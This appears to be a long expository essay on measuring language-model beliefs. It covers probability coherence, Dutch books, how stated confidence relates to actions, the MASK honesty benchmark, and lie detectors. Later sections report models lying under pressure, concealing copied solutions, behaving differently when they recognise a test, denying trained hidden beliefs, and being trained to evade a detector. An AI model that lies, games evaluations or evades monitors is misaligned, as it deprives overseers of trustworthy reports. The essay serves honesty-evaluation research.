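In the simplest test, the auditor asks in separate sessions how likely our patient is to be ill and how likely to be healthy, then checks whether the two probabilities add up to 1. The questions have to be separate because a softmax over "ill" and "healthy" adds up to 1 automatically. The auditor can also ask about conjunctions. A model that gives "ill" 0.7 can't coherently give "ill and feverish" 0.8.

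The law of total probability is more demanding. Suppose the model states 0.70 for our patient, who is about to have a blood test. Asked about the test, it gives a positive result a probability of 0.4. It also says that the probability of illness would be 0.9 after a positive result and 0.4 after a negative one. The weighted average of these is

$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60$.

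The model has now given one proposition two probabilities, 0.70 and 0.60. The arithmetic doesn't show which answer caused the inconsistency. If the model had assigned a positive result a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the average would have been 0.70.

Philosophers traditionally express such a gap in terms of bets. Someone who traded at the model's probabilities would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the patient is ill. They would also sell an equivalent package of bets, on the test result and on illness given each result, for 60 cents. They would then lose 10 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

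Incoherence also makes a model's probabilities less accurate. If a model gives "ill" 0.7 and "healthy" 0.4, its two Brier scores add up to 0.25 when the patient is ill and 0.85 when the patient is healthy. Lowering both numbers by 0.05 makes them coherent and reduces the totals to 0.245 and 0.845, so the correction improves accuracy in either case. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth by this measure, whichever outcome is true. But coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong, as with the young doctor who gives illness 0.95 and health 0.05.

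### From GPT-4 to current models

An early study of these errors in language models came in 2024 from Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. Each model judged the events separately and in combination, and Zhu and Griffiths put the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of these was

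$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$.

This sum adds one more term than it subtracts, and it came out too high. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero, and sums with two extra added terms were further off. People show the same pattern. The larger models deviated less than the smaller ones, but none was fully coherent.

One explanation, first developed for people, is that each answer combines a small sample of imagined cases with a prior that favours probabilities near 0.5. With a sample of 8 and a mild prior, an underlying probability of $\theta$ produces an average answer of $0.8\theta + 0.1$. Zhu and Griffiths prefer this explanation to a rival based on random noise, although their data didn't distinguish between the two.

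Under this formula, 0.7 for "ill" becomes 0.66 and 0.3 for "healthy" becomes 0.34. These still add up to 1, so the complement test doesn't detect the bias. An auditor can detect it by splitting the possibilities into three, such as healthy, mildly ill and severely ill, because the answers then add up to 1.1.

Current models make fewer of the crudest errors. In the English tests of *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. But on a second set of questions, which tested whether a probability moves in the right direction as a quantity in the question increases, all five models got the direction wrong in 28% to 33% of cases.

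The number's coherence also depends on how the auditor obtains it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation were from adding up to 1. The gap was 0.122 for stated probabilities and 0.293 for first-token probabilities. Jev, a model that returns probabilities directly, had a gap of 0.064. Jev was less coherent when given three exhaustive and mutually exclusive labels, for which its probabilities added up to about 1.14 instead of 1.

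Some violations of coherence are real but small. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on 100 cases, each with 14 related questions about a stock on a given day. A trader exploiting the model's inconsistencies would have made a guaranteed profit averaging about 0.2% of the money staked, and at least 1% in six cases. Rounding could explain a profit of no more than 0.005%.

Even the best models differ in how closely they follow the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found a 4.5-fold spread among seven frontier models, and models that reasoned for longer were no more coherent. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions and was a sign that the model's answer was wrong. The test is therefore useful to a hospital that can't confirm diagnoses. A gap between 0.70 and 0.60 is a reason to distrust the forecast for this patient, even if the model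 is well calibrated on average.

### Updating on imagined patients

A Bayesian's probabilities should also stay consistent with one another as evidence arrives. Suppose a prompt lists ten patients with the same kind of record, seven of them ill, and the model gives an eleventh a 0.7 chance of illness. The auditor has the model generate the eleventh patient's outcome, adds it to the list, and asks for the twelfth patient's chance of illness.

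Inventing a patient provides no new information, so the average prediction shouldn't change. A Bayesian who relies only on the ten listed patients would move from 0.7 to 8/11 after an invented ill patient and to 7/11 after a healthy one. The average is $0.7 \times 8/11 + 0.3 \times 7/11 = 0.7$. A model that moved to 0.80 and 0.65 would average 0.755, so inventing patients would make it more confident, on average, that patients like these are ill.

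This requirement is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, define it as

$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$ for every $k > 0$,

where $Z_{1:n}$ are the observations so far. The next patient and the one $k$ places further on must have the same probability of being ill until somebody observes the patients in between.

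Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data from a known process. The property held over short invented sequences, but predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't fall with more data in the way a Bayesian's would. They conclude that learning from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian, contrary to a popular theory, and call the drift an introspective hallucination.

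The practical risk is clearest in their example of a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. If the company has a model fill in the missing results, the company's conclusion may depend on whose result the model fills in first, although the order of the patients carries no information.

All these models are old, and the test is about sequences of data rather than a single stated belief. A model could also easily pass the test by ignoring the data. If it returned 0.7 whatever the list contained, it would satisfy the property perfectly, because adding invented patients would never change its output.

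### Incoherent people have beliefs too

Incoherence does not prove that a model has no beliefs, because by that standard people would have none either. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo report two experiments, with 500 and 274 participants, in which individuals held inconsistent beliefs at the same time. For example, someone may know that whales are mammals and that mammals have hair, but still deny that whales have hair.

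Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a norm of consistency. A toaster isn't subject to that norm, so it is arational. On their view, a base model is more like the toaster, because it learns from text full of contradictions and its task doesn't require it to resolve them. But inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, so a model trained to be truthful is subject to the norm, and its incoherence would be a fault in its beliefs.

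This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single violation as a refutation. But anyone who uses it to excuse every violation needs separate evidence that the model has beliefs, since any list of unrelated numbers could be called a very irrational set of credences.

The size and pattern of the violations help show whether the answers reflect a single credence. If a model's answers about our patient stay within a few hundredths of 0.65, a single credence reported with slight noise would explain them well. If they move by 0.3 when the question changes from "ill" to "healthy", the doctor can't record any particular number as the credence. For the patient with 0.70 and 0.60, she could say at most that the model leans towards illness, with a strength of about 0.6 to 0.7.

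### Comparing a stated number with choices

If a system states a 0.7 probability of illness but prescribes a treatment that we calculate is justified only above 0.8, the two may still be consistent. The 0.8 threshold depends on what we assume about the system's priorities. If the system gives more weight to avoiding missed illness than we assumed, its choice fits 0.7. Most tests of this kind have the same weakness, because nobody knows what a language model prefers.

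In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a probability in one session and for a decision about the same patient in another, then compare both with the true diagnosis. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decisions, two conditions must hold, whatever the model's preferences are.

The first condition is that the action adds no information about the outcome once the stated probability is known. This is written $a \perp \theta \mid p$, where $a$ is the action, $\theta$ is whether the patient is ill and $p$ is the stated probability. If a model states 0.7 for 100 patients and treats only 50 of them, the condition requires illness to be equally common in the treated and untreated groups.

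| | Treated patients who are ill | Untreated patients who are ill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Condition fails | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 of 100 |

The stated 0.7 is calibrated in both rows. In the second row, though, the model's choices separate patients with a 90% rate of illness from patients with a 50% rate. Something in the records is affecting the treatment decisions without affecting the stated number. An observer who knew only the number would have an average Brier score of 0.21. If she also knew whether the model treated each patient, she could predict 0.9 or 0.5 instead, and her score would improve by 19%, to 0.17.

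Recalibration can't fix this, because it would give all 100 patients the same new number.

Rounding alone can cause a small failure. If a model's credences are 0.66 for half of these patients and 0.74 for the other half, it may write "70%" for everyone but treat only the second half. Its actions then provide information about its credences that the written number omits. If the credences are accurate, knowing the action improves the Brier score by less than 1%, so rounding of this size couldn't explain a gap like the one in the table.

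Second, the model's choices must move in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. If the only options are to treat or not to treat, the share of patients the model treats must never fall as the number rises, or must never rise if treatment suits healthy patients better. A model that treats 20% of patients at a stated 0.3, 80% at 0.5 and 30% at 0.7 fails, because no stable preference makes treatment more attractive at 0.5 than at both 0.3 and 0.7.

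With more actions, each action $a$ gets a value $d_a$ for how much better its result is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. If $q_a(p)$ is the share of patients who get action $a$ at stated probability $p$, then

$\sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a$

must never fall as $p$ rises. The auditor doesn't need to know the values. A computer looks for any set of values, not all equal, that makes the sum behave.

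Neither condition is enough alone. A model that picks both its numbers and its actions at random satisfies the first, because random actions contain no information about anyone's health.

Yamin and colleagues prove that such a test can establish only these two conditions. Both hold exactly when some nearly rational agent, whose true credence is the stated number, would produce the same pattern of numbers, actions and outcomes. "Nearly rational" is a broad category here, covering agents who choose partly at random, are reluctant to depart from a default policy, or have preferences that an observer can't fully see.

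The only restriction is that the agent's preferences may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but on nothing else in the record. Otherwise the auditor could explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent likes treating patients with exactly this record.

The theorem shows only that a passing model is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from an agent who believes the number. The model might still not believe the number, and Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

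### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The data for the first two came from real patients, and an expert in paediatric medicine built statistical models for the others. For each task, they used 200 cases and asked the models being tested about each case five times. Those models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

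The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of task and model setting. To see how serious these failures were, the researchers measured how much knowing the action reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis.

| Model setting | Average reduction in error from knowing the action | Tasks with strictly monotone choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
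| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The gaps are small on average for the strongest models, so their stated probabilities contain most of the information about illness that their decisions reveal. But the gaps vary widely between tasks. For heart disease, knowing the action reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek R1. A model's good result on fever therefore doesn't show that its stated probability captures everything its decisions reveal about heart disease.

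Choices were strictly monotone in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the results were compatible with choices that sometimes didn't move but never moved the wrong way. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition. The diabetes task had no strictly monotone results and the lowest average score.

The models also broke the law of total probability by more than a statistical model trained on the true rates did, and no language model was consistently the best. The models that did well on the decision tests weren't necessarily the coherent ones, so an auditor can't substitute either kind of test for the other.

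### Bets, searches and declined answers

Bets are the traditional test of credence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for probabilities on questions from Metaculus, then told them the market's probability and had them bet. A model that gives an event 0.7 when the market gives it 0.5 should bet "Yes". No model bet on the side that fitted its number more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini bet against their own numbers more than half the time.

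The models' bets were at least consistent. Pal and colleagues told each model to maximise either expected money or its expected logarithm, and the directions of its bets under the two instructions had a correlation of about 0.9. This suggests that something stable guided the betting and that the elicited probability wasn't a good measure of it.

A less interesting explanation is that the models backed the likelier outcome instead of the underpriced one. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the market gives it 0.9, the right bet is "No", even though the event will probably happen. Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could bet sensibly on a coin toss, and all but one chose the right side every time. But neither side of a fair coin is likelier, so that check couldn't expose this mistake.

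In one of their experiments that didn't involve prices, the models could use a search tool that they had been told would return correct answers. They used it more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models and measures it was close to zero. In another, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were only somewhat more likely to keep answers in which they had more confidence.

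How well a model was calibrated was a poor predictor of any of this behaviour. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, though a correlation based on seven models is very rough.

Newer models act more consistently when the same decision is described in different ways. Smolin and Wilder described the same choice as a probability threshold, as a pair of costs and as a bet. For example, a model should act above a probability of 20% if a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was described as a bet. The strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, showed almost no difference and came closest to the thresholds in their instructions. Pal and colleagues' results on bets are therefore a poor guide to the best current models, although the two experiments differed.

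Models still have difficulty declining to answer, which they should do more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rises. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty and found that stated confidence hardly changed, which is correct because a penalty isn't evidence about the answer. But the models failed to decline when they should have, and they would have scored significantly higher if they had used their stated confidence to decide when to answer.

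### Changing the confidence from inside

All of this evidence is correlational. If a model states low confidence and declines to answer, the low confidence may have caused it to decline, or an obscure name in the question may have separately caused both. An intervention that changes the model's internal state while keeping the question fixed can distinguish these possibilities.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried this on factual questions with four options. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in four phases:

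1. The models answered 1,000 questions and couldn't decline. The researchers recorded the token probability of each answer, adjusted by a temperature, and separately asked the model to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's activations while it answered 500 questions with that option.
4. The instructions told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%.

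In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easy it was to find relevant information on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its adjusted token probability was about 77%.

For the intervention, the researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups didn't differ in accuracy. Subtracting the second group's average activations from the first's gave a direction in the network. Adding this direction while Gemma answered other questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. Across the strongest settings, abstention ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%, compared with about 28%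 without intervention.

In the fourth phase, higher thresholds led to more abstention, as they should, but the models didn't apply them literally. When its confidence was 80%, GPT-4o should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

### What each measure of confidence predicts

The two measures from the first phase differed a lot in quality. The last two columns show how much adding each measure to a statistical model that already uses the other improves its predictions of abstention in the second phase. The improvement is in pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of fit that is 0 when the predictions are no better than those based on the overall abstention rate alone.

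| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | Gain from stated | Gain from token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

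The token probabilities look better than the stated ratings in the calibration columns partly because the researchers had corrected only the token probabilities. Before the correction, the token probabilities had the larger error in three of the four models. A correction fitted to the stated ratings reduced their error to 0.032 or less. The AUROC columns are a fairer comparison, and the token probabilities were clearly better there at separating right answers from wrong ones.

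Even so, each measure predicted abstention independently of the other in all four models. For Gemma, the stated rating contributed more to predicting abstentions than the token probability did, even though it was barely better than chance at identifying correct answers. This is evidence that the rating is connected to what the model does.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that both measures are partial readings of a richer internal state. Gemma's activations just before its answer predicted each measure well, and once the activations were known, neither measure helped much in predicting the other. The activations also helped predict abstention even after accounting for both measures, so something else in the network affects the decision.

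### Where the causal evidence stops

The intervention shows that a direction in Gemma's activations controls whether it answers. This is more than a correlation, because Gemma answers a question under one setting and abstains on the same question under another. An obscure name in the question can't explain that difference.

It is less clear that the direction represents confidence in being right. The researchers found it by comparing strong and weak preferences for answering over abstaining, so it might partly represent a readiness to answer. They estimate that 67% of its effect came through shifting probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% through changing the decision rule. The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability. Moving probability away from "abstain" would therefore reduce abstention almost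 by definition, whatever the probability represented.

The first-phase measures, taken before Gemma had the option to abstain, predicted when it would later abstain. This is the better reason to connect the direction with confidence. Together, the phases are fairly good evidence that something like confidence drives abstention. But the direct intervention was tested on only one model, using multiple-choice questions that it answered without written reasoning.

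Confidence was also a rather poor guide to which questions Gemma should answer. At the strongest low-confidence setting, Gemma answered a third of the questions and got 59% of those right. At the strongest high-confidence setting, it answered 93% and got 54% of those right, so answering far fewer questions improved its accuracy by only about five percentage points.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that, in four models that answer directly, stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would later stick with its answer or abstain than whether the answer was right. The same was true of four reasoning models. The paper also identifies a direction in Gemma 4's activations that is specific to stated confidence. Moving the activations along it changed how often the model abstained.

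This strengthens the evidence that the stated number is connected to choice, but it also suggests that the number might measure the model's commitment to its answer. A doctor can be determined to act on a diagnosis without being equally sure of it, perhaps because she dislikes changing her mind. Her determination would predict her behaviour very well but the patient's illness badly. Her credence in the diagnosis should also guide her choices, but it should respond to evidence about whether the patient is ill. If a model's "90%" guides its choices but doesn't respond to evidence about its answer, it may be closer to a measure of commitment.

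## Use a measured belief in an honesty evaluation

An honesty evaluation compares what a model asserts with what it believes. An auditor who measures the belief wrongly will accuse an honest model of lying or miss a real lie. She therefore needs the credence claim, because even an excellent forecast of our patient's illness is useless for this evaluation if it isn't what the model believes.

A report about our patient can be honest or dishonest, and it can also be accurate or inaccurate:

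| | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The model's credence is 0.7 and it reports 0.7 | Its credence is 0.95, but it reports 0.7 because it has learned to copy a specialist |
| Inaccurate | Its credence is 0.95 and it reports 0.95 | Its credence is 0.7, but it reports 0.95 to make the patient accept treatment |

A model that copied the specialist on every record would be calibrated, but it would be dishonest, at least in Lin and colleagues' sense, because its output would misrepresent what it represents internally. If it output its own 0.95 instead, it would be honest though overconfident, like the young doctor from the specialist clinic.

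The auditor therefore shouldn't recalibrate her measure of belief on patients' outcomes, as a forecaster would. Her evaluation would then test accuracy instead of honesty. Suppose the measure correctly reads 0.95 for both of these models, and a correction fitted to past diagnoses changes it to 0.7. She would accuse the overconfident model of exaggerating and clear the model that copies the specialist.

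### How the MASK benchmark identifies a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. Some prompts ask for disinformation outright, while others put the model in a role where the truth is inconvenient.

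The test has four steps:

1. The model answers the pressure prompt once.
2. Without the pressure, it answers a direct question about the proposition three times. For a yes/no proposition, it also answers two related questions.
3. A second language model works out which answer each reply commits to. A reply like "some people say" commits to nothing.
4. A program compares the pressured answer with the neutral one, and counts a lie if they differ.

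If the neutral answers conflict, MASK records "no belief" and doesn't count a lie. It doesn't count evasive replies as lies either. It also doesn't check each case for intent to mislead, because Ren and colleagues tried to build that intent into the scenarios.

MASK can detect a lie that happens to be true because it compares the model's statement with the model's belief. A model that wrongly believes a drug is safe, and asserts under pressure that it is dangerous, has lied. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) defines lies more narrowly in its study of lie detectors. A reply counts as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. This definition excludes the lie about the drug, but it leaves less doubt that the model knew the answer.

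Ren and colleagues report lie rates from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The contributors wrote their prompts adversarially against a set of models from 2024, so these rates measure how readily models lie when somebody is trying to make them, not how often they lie in ordinary use.

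### Which claim the elicited belief supports

MASK works only if the neutral answer expresses what the model believes. That belief can be true or false, so MASK doesn't need the forecast claim. Some evidence suggests that neutral answers do express beliefs. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied in its previous reply, and its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

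But all of this evidence consists of more answers, and none of it involves a choice that depends on the belief. A sceptic could say that MASK measures whether a model's statements change under pressure, which is worth knowing even about a system with no beliefs but isn't quite the same as whether the model lies. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem also raises the worry that the neutral answer might itself be only what evaluators would accept.

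MASK also elicits a yes or no, so it can't distinguish a credence of 0.6 from one of 0.99. Asking three times doesn't necessarily help. A model that has a credence of 0.6 and answers "Yes" 60% of the time would give the same answer three times with probability $0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.28$, so the direct questions alone would usually lead MASK to record no belief. In 23% of the cases where all three answers agreed, the recorded belief would be "No". But a model with the same credence that always gives its best guess would answer "Yes" every time, just as it would with a credence of 0.99.

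### Honesty scores in 2026

The highest score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, is 96.28%. The score is the share of examples on which the model doesn't lie, so it also counts evasive replies and cases where the model has no belief, which together make up about 25% to 35% of examples. Suppose that out of 100 examples, a model lies on 4, answers honestly on 66, and evades or has no belief on 30. Its score is 96%, but it lied on 5.7% of the 70 examples where MASK could compare a clear statement with a clear belief.

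In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its creators defended counting evasions, because a model that always evades has told no lies. The team kept the no-belief cases in the main score because they weren't sure it was fair to drop different examples for different models. Both choices are reasonable, but keeping the no-belief cases lets a model improve its honesty score by answering neutral questions inconsistently.

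The judging step introduces errors too. On 150 examples that Ren and colleagues labelled by hand, the automated verdict disagreed with theirs 13.6% of the time. The judge must mistake honest answers for lies much less often than that when it grades the best recent models, because they score as high as 96%, but it could still be missing lies.

Anthropic publishes MASK results for its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model did worse than the models Anthropic had released since Claude Mythos Preview. It was more likely to follow system prompts that asked for conspiracy theories, such as that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning described the claim as false but the reply as low-harm. That reasoning is better evidence of belief than a neutral answer, because it comes from the same session as the false statement.

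The card also reports other measures that bear on honesty, and they need different assumptions about belief:

- Factual questions: a model answers from memory on 41 topics, and its score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, with nothing for abstaining. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. A sincere mistake costs as much as a lie, so this measures knowledge and the willingness to guess.
- Copied answers: a model gets a coding task whose solution is already somewhere in the files. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. The auditor needs no belief question here, because the model's actions reveal that it found the solution. But leaving something out isn't asserting a falsehood, and MASK excludes omissions.
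- Internal states: a separate network translates the model's activations into English, and an investigator model looks for differences from what the model wrote. In some transcripts, the model seemed to consider a caveat important but left it out.

### When a contradiction isn't a lie

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the clearly labelled examples of deception they need to test a detector. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something, but several of its objections also apply to plain lying.

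The model may be playing a part. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that everything was secure, and surrounded its answer with stage directions about its rigid posture and racing pulse. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but an actor isn't lying when he speaks false lines to an audience that knows it's watching a play.

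Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most groups of these prompts much less plausible than a control set of real prompts. When asked to guess the job of the prompts' author, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was AI safety researcher. This doesn't prove that the model was playing a role when it answered the prompts, because it may have noticed that they were artificial only when questioned about them.

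A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Comparing its claim to be Qwen with its neutral answer would classify the claim as a lie. But getting Gemini to give up this identity was very hard, whereas after MASK prompts it nearly always dropped its role when told it could. Instructing Gemini to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself.

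The same thing could easily happen in a hospital. Suppose a model's credence that our patient is ill is 0.7 under a neutral prompt. The pressure prompt includes an instruction to be reassuring, but also a negative blood test result that lowers the credence to 0.3. If the model then answers "No", it is being honest, because it now thinks the patient is probably not ill. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that presented new evidence, but an auditor can't always tell what a model will treat as evidence. She wants to know the model's credence when it answered, but any question she asks in that session is subject to the same pressure to lie.

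Some false answers are closer to reflexes than to attempts to deceive. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, it may have learned only to respond to the name, with no aim of misleading Alice. In another test, a user claimed to be building a biological weapon and demanded a single-letter answer to a question about viruses. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal this.

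Newer models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment that added one line to a coding task, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high honesty score on prompts the model can recognise as tests may therefore not carry over to the clinic.

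### Reading the belief from the activations

A probe could in principle avoid the problem of pressure, since it reads the model's internal state while the model makes the statement. But the truth probes tested in Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* failed on negated statements, so an auditor using one could accuse a model of lying when it honestly asserts that a patient does not have the disease. Contrast-consistent search is no more reliable, since a probe can minimize its loss without finding truth.

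Later researchers trained probes on lying itself, using pairs of prompts that told a model to be honest or to deceive. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that such a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

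The best argument against the sceptics comes from the same paper. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They prompted each model to lie about trivia that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. So the early failures may partly reflect weak models, and whatever distinguishes a lie inside a model may become easier to find as models improve.

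But these lies were told on instruction, which may be role-play, so Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or behaviour and deny it. One believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but claimed to know nothing about the user's gender when asked. The translation is good evidence of the belief because it shows the belief affecting something other than what the model says about it. The researchers found little evidence of such beliefs in seven families of older test models, so some earlier detectors may have failed because there was no lie to detect.

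The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly judged honest, so chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
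| Token probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, although its classifications were close to chance. This suggests that much of the error came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary replies and which didn't suit these models.

A language model that read the subject's written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score overstates how well the method works, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the hidden belief was visible in that reasoning. Future models may reveal less, as OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability (roughly, how much an observer can learn from what it writes) is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

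Developers can also train a model to defeat a detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to evade the paper's own internal measure of withheld knowledge and recommends using that measure as one signal among several. Cooney and colleagues similarly think detectors could contribute to an audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

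### How many of the flagged answers are lies

Even a fairly accurate measure of belief produces mostly false accusations when lies are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 yes/no answers and 50 of them are lies. The auditor's measure gets the model's belief right 90% of the time, whether or not the model is lying, and whenever it gets the belief wrong, her verdict is wrong too. She flags 45 of the 50 lies and 95 of the 950 honest answers. The chance that a flagged answer is a lie is

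$\dfrac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \dfrac{45}{140} \approx 0.32$.

The false-alarm rate matters most here. The detectors in the last two rows of the table have the same balanced accuracy, 0.65, but very different uses.

| Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 73.2% | 1% | 37 | 10 | 79% |
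| 31% | 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 65% | 35% | 33 | 333 | 9% |

If the auditor reported the share of flagged answers in the first row as the lie rate, she would get 14%, nearly three times too high. If she knows her detection and false-alarm rates, she can correct this by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates, which gives $(0.14 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.05$. But this doesn't tell her which 45 of the 140 flagged answers are lies. The correction is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed rates. If the true false-alarm rate were 12% and she assumed 10%, she would estimate a lie rate of about 7%.

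Requiring two measures to agree helps a lot if their errors are independent. Two such measures, each right 90% of the time, would agree in flagging about 41 lies and 10 honest answers. But a misleading prompt could easily make both wrong at once.

### Is it a lie to assert something at credence 0.6?

So far the auditor has treated belief as a yes or no. With credences, her verdict depends on how confident a model must be before she counts it as believing something. Suppose a model asserts "the patient is ill". If belief only requires thinking something more likely than not, the model lies when it thinks the statement is probably false. A stricter threshold, say 90%, means it lies only when it is at least that sure the statement is false. The auditor can separately ask whether the model was confident enough to assert the statement without qualification.

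| Credence that the patient is ill | Lie if the statement seems probably false | Lie only if at least 90% sure it is false | Confident enough, if that takes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.40 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.60 | No | No | No |
| 0.95 | No | No | Yes |

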